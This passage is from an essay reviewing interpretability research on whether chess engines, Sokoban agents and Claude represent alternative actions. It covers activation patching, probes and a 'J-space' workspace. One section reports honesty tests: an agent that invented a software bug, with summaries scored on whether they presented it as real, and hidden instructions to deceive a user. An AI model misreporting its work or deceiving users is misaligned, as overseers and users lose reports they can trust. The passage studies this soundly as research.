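The network needs a simple program around it to play. For each legal move, the program gives the network the position and that move, and the network returns a score. The program then plays the move with the highest score. The alternatives are explicit here, but the program supplies them. Together, the program and the network resemble the junction robot with stored values, except that the network calculates each value on demand.

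Ruoss and colleagues used small networks to compare this design with two others. One scores positions, so the program has to try each legal move and choose the one that leads to the worst position for the opponent. The other predicts Stockfish's move directly.

| What the network predicts | How the program gets a move | Puzzles solved, same games | Relative rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
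| The value of a move | Asks about every legal move | 83.3% | +252 |
| The value of a position | Makes every legal move and asks about the result | 77.5% | +264 |
| Stockfish's move | Asks once | 65.7% | 0 |

The two designs that go through the moves one by one outperformed the direct predictor by about 250 rating points, even when all three networks had the same number of training examples. This comparison does not show that listing the alternatives caused the improvement, because each of the direct predictor's examples gave only the best move and nothing about how good the others were. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that richer examples would largely close the gap, but they did not test this.

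The direct predictor also selects among alternatives. Its last layer has 1,968 outputs, one for every move that chess notation allows, and the program plays the legal move with the highest output. The network has also learned which moves are available. In ordinary test positions, its top output was a legal move 99.5% of the time. The network that scores moves gave a legal move the top score 0.5% of the time, because its training never included illegal moves. It can rank legal moves, but the program has to supply them.

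Other researchers have continued this work. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the developers of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, aims for playing strength instead of imitating a search. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that its networks play better than their own at a similar size. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a network trained with the newer Stockfish 17 to produce a move for any position.

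### What search adds

Researchers can measure how much search contributes in Leela and DeepMind's AlphaZero. Each program normally combines search with a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Ruoss and colleagues entered three versions of each program in a tournament.

| | Network's suggested move | Best position after one move, by the network's estimate | Search with 400 simulations |
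|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Trying every legal move and estimating the result added 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. Searching further added another 478 and 440. By the usual formula, a player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

of the available points. A lead of 440 points gives 93%. Each program with search would therefore beat the same program looking one move ahead in the great majority of games. Part of the gain from looking one move ahead may have another cause, since suggesting moves and estimating who is winning are different skills that the networks learned from different signals.

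So explicit comparison still helps a great deal, even when the network's initial output is good. The search also relies on that output to determine which moves it explores most, much as the cook relies on habit to bring dishes to mind.

### Future moves inside Leela

Leela's network plays chess well even without its search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that it had learned to look ahead. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, with a separate set of internal numbers, or activations, for each of the 64 squares. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

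In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's later move should affect its decision to move the knight now. To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original one. This technique, called activation patching, shows whether the network's decision depended on the information at that square.

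It did need the information at the square where White's next move would land, h4 in the example. In the tenth layer, patching this square lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important square in each puzzle, among those not directly involved in the first move or the alteration, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

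The team also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple program that reads particular information from a network's activations. It identified White's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same type of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

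The experiments give good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. But the team selected difficult puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, and it studied only the best line of play. An agent could follow one promising line without comparing it with others, as the fire commanders did.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, went on to test whether the network represents alternatives. Cruz found 609 positions with two good lines of play, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines, and it shows that Leela can represent in some detail an alternative it does not take. But the two moves were nearly tied, so we can't infer that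 the network treats clearly worse moves the same way. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the most distant were faint. Cruz accepts that the findings may reflect sophisticated pattern matching instead of true planning.

### Finding the right move and not playing it

An agent may represent the best alternative and still not take it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle or late layer, but the full network played a different move. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

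Leela had still looked ahead in these cases. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of the puzzles, future moves were still present in the network and still affected its output. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safety caused the errors, so they altered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

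The network's estimates of the chance of winning could also have revealed its mistake. In 97% of the puzzles, it gave the player whose turn it was a better chance after the correct move than after the move it had played. But it evaluates only the position it receives as input, so a separate program has to make both moves, input the resulting positions and compare the estimates. The network contained the alternatives, but choosing the better one required this external comparison.

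The last layer, where most of the overriding happens, greatly improves play overall, so the preference for safety is not simply a defect. The complete network had a tournament rating of 2268, compared with 1670 when only its last layer was removed. Puzzles are unusual because the winning move so often looks reckless. Still, this overriding counts against any view that representing the alternatives is enough for choosing well. It also makes experiments like the one on future moves harder to interpret, because a network may not follow a good plan found inside it.

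### Plans for pushing boxes

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that became very good at the game through model-free reinforcement learning, without a built-in search procedure. The network repeats its internal computation several times before each move, and it plays better when given extra time to compute before moving.

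In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such a network plans. To count as planning, it had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes on the network's activations at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen.

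Together, the probes' outputs looked like routes across the board. The routes extended forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving. In one example, a short route appeared first, but it was blocked, and a longer one replaced it.

The team then altered the plans. It built levels where the agent normally took a short route instead of a long one. The researchers added the activity pattern that the probes associated with "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random patterns of a similar size succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

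The network therefore uses the plans that the probes detect. The theorem of Richens and colleagues did not establish this. However, the probes are limited in detecting rejected plans because they give only one answer per square, so they cannot show that a box might go either down or right.

### What happens to the losing route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a way to see both routes. Working with a similar network, they discovered that they could read plans directly from its activations without probes. The network has sets of numbers, one for each square of the board, which the researchers call path channels. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

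1. It marks possible first steps next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends these into routes, a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Where a route runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it.
4. Where two routes for the same box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both were active at first, with similar strength, but within a couple of moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

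The network therefore explicitly represents the rejected route in the same way as the chosen one, but only for a short time, while the routes compete. Afterwards only the chosen route remains, so a researcher who examined the network too late might conclude that it had never represented an alternative.

The network represents alternative routes in separate states and generally prefers short ones, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no number in the path channels for a route's length. A short route tends to win because it connects a box to a target sooner and can then suppress the others. Representing the alternatives explicitly is therefore a different requirement from representing the reasons for choosing among them.

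Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, and to 37 path channels chosen at random, by 41.3%. The network thus relied heavily on its stored plans to solve levels. The researchers also found that the connections that extend a route encode where each push would move a box, so training had given the network part of a model of the game.

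The network may also resemble a workspace in one respect, since four of its channels copy the agent's next move to every square of the board. But these channels carry the result of the competition between routes, not the routes themselves, and they seem to be used mainly by the component that outputs the move. The planning happens through connections between neighbouring squares, which supports the view that an agent can plan without a workspace.

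*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of this type of network, found that the network's plans predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. It also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it touches a box. Training had rewarded this habit, so the agent could take this extra time without first deliberating about whether to do so, which is one way to stop the regress of decisions about deciding.

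### Three things a network can lack

When people say that a network plays "without search", they may mean that nobody programmed a search into it, that it has not learned one, or that it does not represent alternatives. One of these claims can be true of a system without the others being true.

| System | Programmed search | Learned search | Separate states for alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela with its search | Yes | Some look-ahead | Yes |
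| Chess network that scores each legal move | Only a list of single moves | Unknown | Yes, supplied from outside |
| Chess network that predicts the move | No | Unknown | A number for each move at the output |
| Leela's network alone | No | Look-ahead, sometimes along two lines | A number for each move, and some future moves |
| Sokoban network | No | Yes | Competing routes, until one wins |
| Junction robot with a fixed rule | No | No | No |

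The entries marked "unknown" affect the case for implicit choice. Jenner and colleagues point out that the searchless chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is similar to Leela's in design and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead too. Its rating is therefore poor evidence that an agent can play like a grandmaster by intuition alone.

A defender of implicit choice can reply that one number per move is a very minimal representation. The engineers provided an output for every move, and only the final selection uses it. In Clark's terms, these numbers are easy to use but have little variety of use. They are still separate states that the selection depends on, so they count as explicit on Kirsh's and Steiner's criteria. A clearer case of implicit choice would be a network that steers a robot by producing a single angle. It would have no separate output for each direction, so researchers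 would have to look further inside the network for any alternatives.

None of the trained networks here is a clear example of choosing well without representing any alternatives. But, like the junction robots, they all started with a fixed list of possible actions.

### Small agents with a workspace

A researcher can find out what a workspace adds by building one into an agent and then removing it. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, did this with small agents in a simulated room, a five-by-five grid. In each episode of up to 32 steps, the agent received two brief cues, moved around the room, and later had to report first one cue and then the other. The agents learned by imitating a program that already knew the solution. Phua states that the agents are not conscious and that the experiments concern only access to information.

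The workspace had four slots of 16 numbers each. Phua trained 20 copies of the agent and then removed slots. The agents reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes with all four slots, 28.1% with two, and 0% with none.

What this shows is less clear. Phua had arranged for information about the cues to reach the agent only through the workspace, so removing the workspace also removed the cues. The comparison agents without a workspace never received the cues and performed at about chance. In a pilot experiment with five trained copies, a different agent with an ordinary memory and no workspace did receive them, and about 80% of its reports were correct, so the task doesn't seem to require a workspace. The result with two slots is also hard to interpret. Two slots should be enough for two cues, but the agents had learned to act with four, so some of the loss may be due to damage from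 the removal rather than limited capacity.

In a further experiment, Phua added random noise to the workspace of agents that read their actions directly from it. Noise only 4% as large as the normal signal reduced correct reports from 100% to 75%. Because the workspace is a shared channel, it spreads errors as widely as information. Two standard methods for making networks more robust did not help.

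Agents that also had a "self-model", a component that monitors the workspace and estimates whether the agent is about to answer correctly, still reported correctly over 80% of the time when the noise was half as large as the signal. They remained robust when Phua switched the self-model off, so the benefit may come from how these agents were built and trained. In a separate experiment, removing the self-model barely changed task accuracy (88.2% instead of 88.5%), but the agents' confidence no longer indicated whether they were right. An agent can therefore select correctly without being able to tell how reliable its selection is.

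These agents are tiny compared with Leela, and they lack the competition to enter the workspace that Baars and Dehaene describe, because each new item goes into the first empty slot. The slots hold cues, which are facts relevant to the choice, while the seven possible actions appear only at the output. To test the workspace view of choice, a researcher would need to put the alternatives themselves into the workspace, give the same information to an agent without a workspace, and compare how well the two choose in situations that neither met in training.

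## What language models represent when they decide

Phua built a workspace into small agents to study it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found something similar in the company's language model Claude, although nobody had built it in. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small part of Claude's internal activity that the model can report, hold on request and use for many different tasks. The researchers call it the J-space. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

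A language model scores every possible next token, so its alternatives are always explicit at the output, in the same minimal way as they are in the chess network with 1,968 outputs. Finding out whether anything earlier in the model represents an alternative is much harder.

### Reading words the model has not written

Claude passes text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. At the first layer, these numbers encode little more than the current token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$ turns them into a score for each token in the vocabulary. At the layers in between, the numbers have no obvious meaning.

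To interpret them, the team asked what a pattern of activity tends to make the model say. Imagine strengthening a pattern slightly in a middle layer and measuring how much the final layer changes, at that position and at every later one. Mathematicians call the table of these rates of change a Jacobian. In any single text, it mixes the pattern's general tendency with whatever that text happens to do with it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

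$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same or a later position. To read some activity $h$, they calculate

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big),$$

where "norm" rescales the numbers and softmax is the formula that also turns scores into probabilities for sampling. The result is a ranked list of words that the activity is disposed to make the model say, now or later. This is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

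The averaging matters because a pattern can raise a word's score in one text and lower it in others. Suppose one pattern raises the score of "charger" by 3, 2 and 1 in three texts, an average of 2. Another raises it by 6 in one text, where the word happens to complete a quotation, and lowers it by 3 in each of the other two, an average of 0. The lens links only the first pattern with "charger".

The lens assigns each token a direction in the residual stream, called its J-lens vector. There are more vectors than dimensions, so combining enough of them could reproduce any activity. The team therefore limited the J-space to activity that a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together in positive amounts. The J-space is a distributed representation with no dedicated units, like the one in the junction robot, where three units carried both "left" and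 "right".

### Swapping and removing a concept

A word could appear in the lens without affecting anything. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without influencing it. To rule it out, the researchers exchanged one concept for another and let the model continue:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

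*V* contains the two J-lens vectors, *c* is the amount of each in the current activity, and σ exchanges the two amounts. Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, (5, 1, 3), the vector for "left" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "right" is (0, 1, 0). The amounts are 5 and 1, so swapping them gives (1, 5, 3), with the third number unchanged. Ablating "left", which means removing it entirely, instead gives (0, 1, 3).

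In one test, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens, and the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". They repeated this across 14 categories, always swapping in an item that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. The new item reached the top five answers in 88% of trials.

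The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of Claude's activity. They recorded the activity when Claude was about to describe a concept and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the activity's variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part, scaled to the same strength, worked in 5%.

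Thinking of a sport is picking in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's sense, since nothing in the request favours soccer. The swap shows where the model holds the result but not how it arrived at it. The lens also gives scores to the other sports. When the team compared ten candidate answers in each category, the lens usually ranked them in the same order as the model's output did, especially in later layers. But the lens scores every token in the vocabulary at every position, so a modest score for "tennis" is poor evidence that the model considered tennis.

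### A winner without a visible rival

Gurnee and colleagues also studied a selection that the model had a reason to make. Claude read a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and was then told that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. The instructions were to consider whether to repeat or switch and to reply with a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. The prompt named both strategies, but only the fitting one was strongly present, so the lens was not just repeating the prompt. When the team swapped the strategies between the two versions, the answer flipped from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one.

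This comes close to choice on the narrower definition. The reported outcome favours one strategy, an internal state represents that strategy, and changing the state changes the answer. List would count this as evidence of causal control. However, the evidence is a single pair of prompts with no reported number of trials, so we don't know how reliable the effect is. The result also doesn't show planning, because the model could have learned that "sad" goes with "switch" without predicting anything about B.

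A reading taken at the end of the prompt does not show what happened to the losing strategy. The model may have represented both strategies and suppressed one before the end of the prompt, as the Sokoban network does with routes. It may have compared them in activity that the lens cannot read. Or it may have mapped "sad" directly to "switch", like the junction robot with a fixed rule.

A rhyming task gave a similar result over a longer stretch of text. Claude had to complete a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the team swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model had been using the planned ending to choose earlier words. A representation of a future action was guiding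 present ones, as in Leela's network. The report mentions only one planned ending, though "night" has many rhymes, so it provides no evidence that the model compared several.

Claude can also settle on an answer before it is allowed to reveal it. In seven prompts, a user asked the model to think of an item from some category and not name it yet. The item Claude later named was typically at or near the top of the lens's ranking while the model was still reading the request. This mostly did not happen in the base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant.

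### Avoiding an answer

An alternative that the model has to reject should be easier to find, and one experiment tested this by adapting the exclusion tasks that psychologists use with people. Claude read a sentence that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about eating croissants, visiting the Louvre and climbing a famous iron tower. The researchers then asked it to name either the country described or a country that the sentence was *not* describing. They kept the 63 items on which Claude gave the implied answer at least 85% probability when asked to name it and at most 15% when asked to avoid it.

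They then removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept, here France, at two depths. The J-space carries meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Removing "France" late in this range, at 75–92%, made the model less likely to say it under either instruction, as if the late vector carried an intention to say the word. Removing it early, at 38–54%, hardly affected naming but made the model fail to avoid France about five times as often. Disturbing the vector of another concept from the same category by the same amount had a much smaller effect.

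Of the experiments on Claude, this one best supports the claim that explicit alternatives matter for choosing well. The model needed a usable representation of the answer it was avoiding to act against a strong tendency, but not to follow that tendency. The support is limited because the failure rate was low to begin with and the model had to represent only the forbidden answer. Nobody tested whether it also represented Spain, Italy and Japan before it named one of them.

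### Intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether intermediate results, which any planner depends on, pass through the J-space. They gave Claude factual prompts with an unstated middle step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where Claude has to identify the spider before it can answer 8. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped it for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

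Across 50 such questions, swapping the middle step made the matching answer the most likely one in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answers themselves, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model was using "spider" before it had computed "8". If the swap had worked only because the vector for "ant" contains some "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

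To find out how much of this depends on the J-space, the researchers built a representation of each middle step without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over different prompts that implied the same concept. They then split each average in two as before and tried the swaps on 90 questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers redirected |
|---|---|
| The concept's J-lens vector | 60% |
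| The part of the representation inside the J-space (10–15% of its variance) | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept prevented from re-entering the J-space | 6% |

Most of what the model encodes about the middle step therefore lies outside the J-space, but the next step makes little direct use of that part. In Kirsh's terms, the information is present both inside and outside the J-space but is ready for use mainly inside it.

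The team also tested variety of use, Clark's other dimension of explicitness. They swapped "France" for "China" in the same way in several prompts, and Claude changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to suit China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Country swaps succeeded most often, in 42 of 48 cases at normal strength, while no number swaps succeeded. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Where the swaps worked, separate processes were combining the shared content with knowledge specific to each process, the pattern He and Wu looked for in their football example.

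Even step-by-step reasoning is only partly visible. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. The researchers then replaced intermediate values with 63 in Sonnet 4.5. Replacing 42 led to the answer 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 raised the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7), so the model applied different operations to the same number depending on its place in the calculation. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

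### Competent behaviour outside the J-space

If the J-space works like a workspace, routine processing should run without it. The researchers gave Claude eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and replaced the language's name in the J-space with another, for example "Spanish" with "French". When asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted.

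"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, although the model used it only in some. A representation can be present, separate and easy to read even when the behaviour in question doesn't depend on it, so finding an alternative represented inside a network doesn't show that the network's choice depends on it.

In another test, Claude continued 11 passages with lines of a fixed width, so it had to choose where to break each line. It did this well, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping every line count in the forties for one in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When Claude was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When asked for the first letter of the count, it answered "F", for forty-six, and the swap changed this to "S".

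Selecting where to end a line is a small decision, but it responds to something that favours one place over another. It is a good example of competent selection without the J-space, but weaker evidence for implicit choice in Steiner's sense, because the count may have a definite state of its own that the lens can't detect.

In the broadest test, researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, across a range of layers, while Claude attempted 14 tasks. They kept any vector whose word was among the model's ten most likely outputs, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning rather than just stop it from saying the answer.

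| Little or no loss | Fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Questions with an unstated middle step |
| Finding the odd one out | Trivia questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Summarising |
| | Decoding a simple cipher |
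| | Writing a sonnet |

The other two tasks used the same school mathematics problems, and Claude's performance fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly.

The multiple-choice result is the most relevant here, because Claude still selected the right option from an explicit list after losing most of its J-space. That counts against the idea that every good selection needs a workspace. But Claude may still have relied on explicit alternatives, since the options were written in the prompt, where later processing could look them up, and the answer letters were probably among the words the researchers spared. The harder tasks gave Claude no list, so it had to produce the candidates itself.

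*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) contains three commentaries that Anthropic invited. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, suggests why a model would divide its work this way. When a model reads the name Michael Jordan, it retrieves "basketball" and much else before it is clear which facts will be needed. Many processes might use "basketball" later, so it is useful to store it in a standard form that they can all read. A private format is enough for information that only one process ever uses. On this account, an alternative should reach the J-space when the model's later use of it can't be predicted. This closely resembles the workspace theorists' argument from new situations.

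### How many alternatives would fit

The J-space is small. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity. Many of them are near-synonyms, so the number of separate ideas is lower. To measure that number, the team had Claude read lists of 80 words and checked which were in the lens at each comma. With unrelated words, about six were present across all the relevant layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. Older words dropped out as new ones arrived.

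When the words were related, by contrast, the lens showed other animals after the model had read just one, and within a few items it showed nearly all 80. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model representing the category rather than recalling each member. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens within a few words.

This affects what we count as representing alternatives. If Claude is choosing a sport and the lens shows many sports, it may be representing "sport" without treating any of them as a candidate. If its options have little in common, such as calling a technician, waiting or taking the tool, a layer may be able to represent only one or two at once. Shanahan's robot and LIDA must consider their options one at a time for a similar reason.

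Calculating something takes more capacity than holding an idea in mind. The researchers told Claude to copy a sentence while concentrating on two things. When these were two ideas, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, both often appeared at the same token, at about the rate expected by chance. When one was an idea and the other a sum, they shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance. The answer to the sum also reached the top of the lens less often, in 72% of trials instead of 95%. A model that silently calculates the outcome of one option may therefore have difficulty representing another at the same time, though nobody has tested this with options.

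The J-space also seems to settle conflicts quickly. The team blended the input for two country names in sentences such as one about the country someone's sister had always wanted to visit. With a 60/40 blend, activity in the early layers was roughly in between the two countries. From about 38% of the way through the layers, where the J-space starts to carry content, the activity was close to one country or the other. Even when the input was most ambiguous, most sentences ended up clearly on one side. The J-space settled somewhat sooner and more sharply than the rest of the activity.

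Interpreting an unclear word differs from choosing between actions, but if competing actions behave like competing meanings, the weaker one would disappear early, and most of the layers that the lens reads well would represent only the stronger one. That would explain why the rival strategy was hard to detect in the repeat-or-switch task.

### Considerations for and against

A choice also needs something that favours one alternative, and training can put such considerations into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues took partly finished tasks that Haiku 4.5 had worked on, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it to answer with relevant ethical principles. They did not train it on what to do in the tasks, and they tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise progress after an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. Summaries were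 scored from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the invented bug as real, and the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training.

Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in the J-space before the model began its summary. Removing 176 vectors of this type raised the score to 0.22, while the untrained model scored 0.25 after the same removal. In a second test, with hidden instructions to deceive a user, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removal raised it only to 0.23. So the considerations in the J-space explain nearly all of the improvement in the first test and part of it in the second. This fits Levy's view that a fact has to be widely available before an agent can respond to it as a reason. It does not show that the model compared an honest summary with a dishonest one.

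A conflict can also appear in the J-space without changing the model's answer. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the opening words of its reply, choosing the option it had previously rejected. Right after those words, "BUT" in capitals was prominent in the lens, much more so than when the reply began with the preferred option. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected. When the opening words stated a factual error, the model corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case.

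Leela's network also represented the better move but played another. Keshet could cite the result too, since the model's output defended a selection that other people had made for it. But something in the model detected that the selection was not the one it would have made, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its outputs are only random draws.

### What the lens can miss

Each J-lens vector stands for a single token, usually a word or part of one. Many alternatives take several words to describe, so one like "go left to the charger" would show up as scattered words, if at all. An extension of the method handles longer words and can swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, changing the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But users must list the words in advance, and the extension sometimes shows the final answer too early.

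The lens gives an unordered collection of words, which is a more serious gap for the study of choice. Suppose a language model steers the junction robot and the lens shows "left", "right", "charger" and "tool". A reader could not tell whether the model has linked the left corridor with the charger, the link a planner must represent. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the model may organise the contents of the J-space in ways the lens does not show.

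Whether a concept appears in the lens or not, the result is therefore hard to interpret. In the first third of the layers the lens gives mostly noise, perhaps because those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or perhaps because the lens fails there. The researchers also can't make sense of some readings from later layers. Nanda adds that removing a J-lens vector probably removes only a fraction of the concept. If the model can still do a task afterwards, it may be using what is left, so some behaviour that seems to bypass the J-space may not actually bypass it.

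Gurnee and colleagues call tasks automatic when they resemble things people do without deliberate focus, but they also suggest using independence from the J-space as a working definition. This would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. The claim is informative only if we can classify the tasks beforehand. That is easy for continuing a Spanish text, but it isn't obvious that recalling trivia should count as flexible and answering exam questions as automatic. The researchers admit that they can't predict in general which computations will use the J-space, and they don't yet know what determines whether a representation enters it.

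### Whether it is a workspace

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark. They see close parallels with the human workspace. In both, the contents are reportable, few in number and useful to many processes, and deliberate reasoning depends on them while routine processing does not. They are particularly struck that training produced this structure although nobody set out to create it, and suggest that a workspace may be a general solution to the problem of flexible processing.

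One major difference they point out is that activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops between areas, whereas Claude's layers run once from first to last for each token. They consider two partial substitutes for these loops: successive layers can carry out successive steps, as in the arithmetic example, and each token the model writes becomes input for the next step. The layers therefore give the model only a fixed number of steps to compare alternatives silently before it has to write something down.

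In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown a sudden ignition in the J-space. They proposed giving the model unclear inputs, and giving it two things to think about. Anthropic added experiments of both kinds, and Dehaene and Naccache now accept that the results point to a system with limited capacity and abrupt transitions. They are still unsure whether its limits resemble those of people. They think full proof would come from varying the strength of an input and showing that the J-space switches on at a threshold while earlier layers respond gradually.

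In a second commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that a model has some representations it can report and use flexibly, and they find the evidence for this strong. The next is that these representations form a single connected stream, in which current contents influence what enters next. They see signs of this but aren't convinced. The strongest is that this stream is a global workspace in the full sense, linking separate specialist modules. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found such modules.

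Butlin and colleagues' doubts are partly about broadcasting. Gurnee and colleagues found that the layers' main processing units amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. They also found a small group of components that copy J-space content from one position in the text to others. Disabling these components reduced Claude's success at reporting a concept the researchers had secretly added to its activity from 54% to 9%, but changed its predicted next token at only 5% of positions. Butlin and colleagues reply that the lens picks out vectors because they affect later output, so we should expect them to have wide effects, even if each does so by a separate route.

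The difference between a set and a stream matters for choice because, if "repeat" and "switch" were both usable but did not influence each other, each alternative would be explicit but nothing would compare them. Butlin and colleagues raise the possibility that models use the J-space to deliberate about options in light of their goals, but leave it for further study.

Nanda is more confident about the basic finding and less interested in the comparison with the brain. He reports that he has replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from a different developer, which makes it unlikely that the J-space is peculiar to Claude. He thinks some of the claimed details of its structure may have other explanations or may not hold in other models, and he takes no firm position on whether the J-space is a global workspace.

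None of the experiments altered an option that the model was about to reject. To test directly whether Claude compares options, researchers could give it two actions with different unstated outcomes and look for both outcomes in the J-space before it answers. They would then improve the outcome of the action it was about to reject there, and leave the other outcome unchanged. If Claude changed its choice, it must have been using its representation of the option it would otherwise have rejected.

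## Alternatives written out and alternatives combined in one vector

Researchers needed a special lens to find out which concepts were active inside Claude. An AI system can also write its alternatives as ordinary text, which people and programs can read directly, or combine several of them in a single list of numbers, called a vector, without putting any into words. In both cases, the alternatives may be present without affecting the choice.

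### Language agents as workspaces

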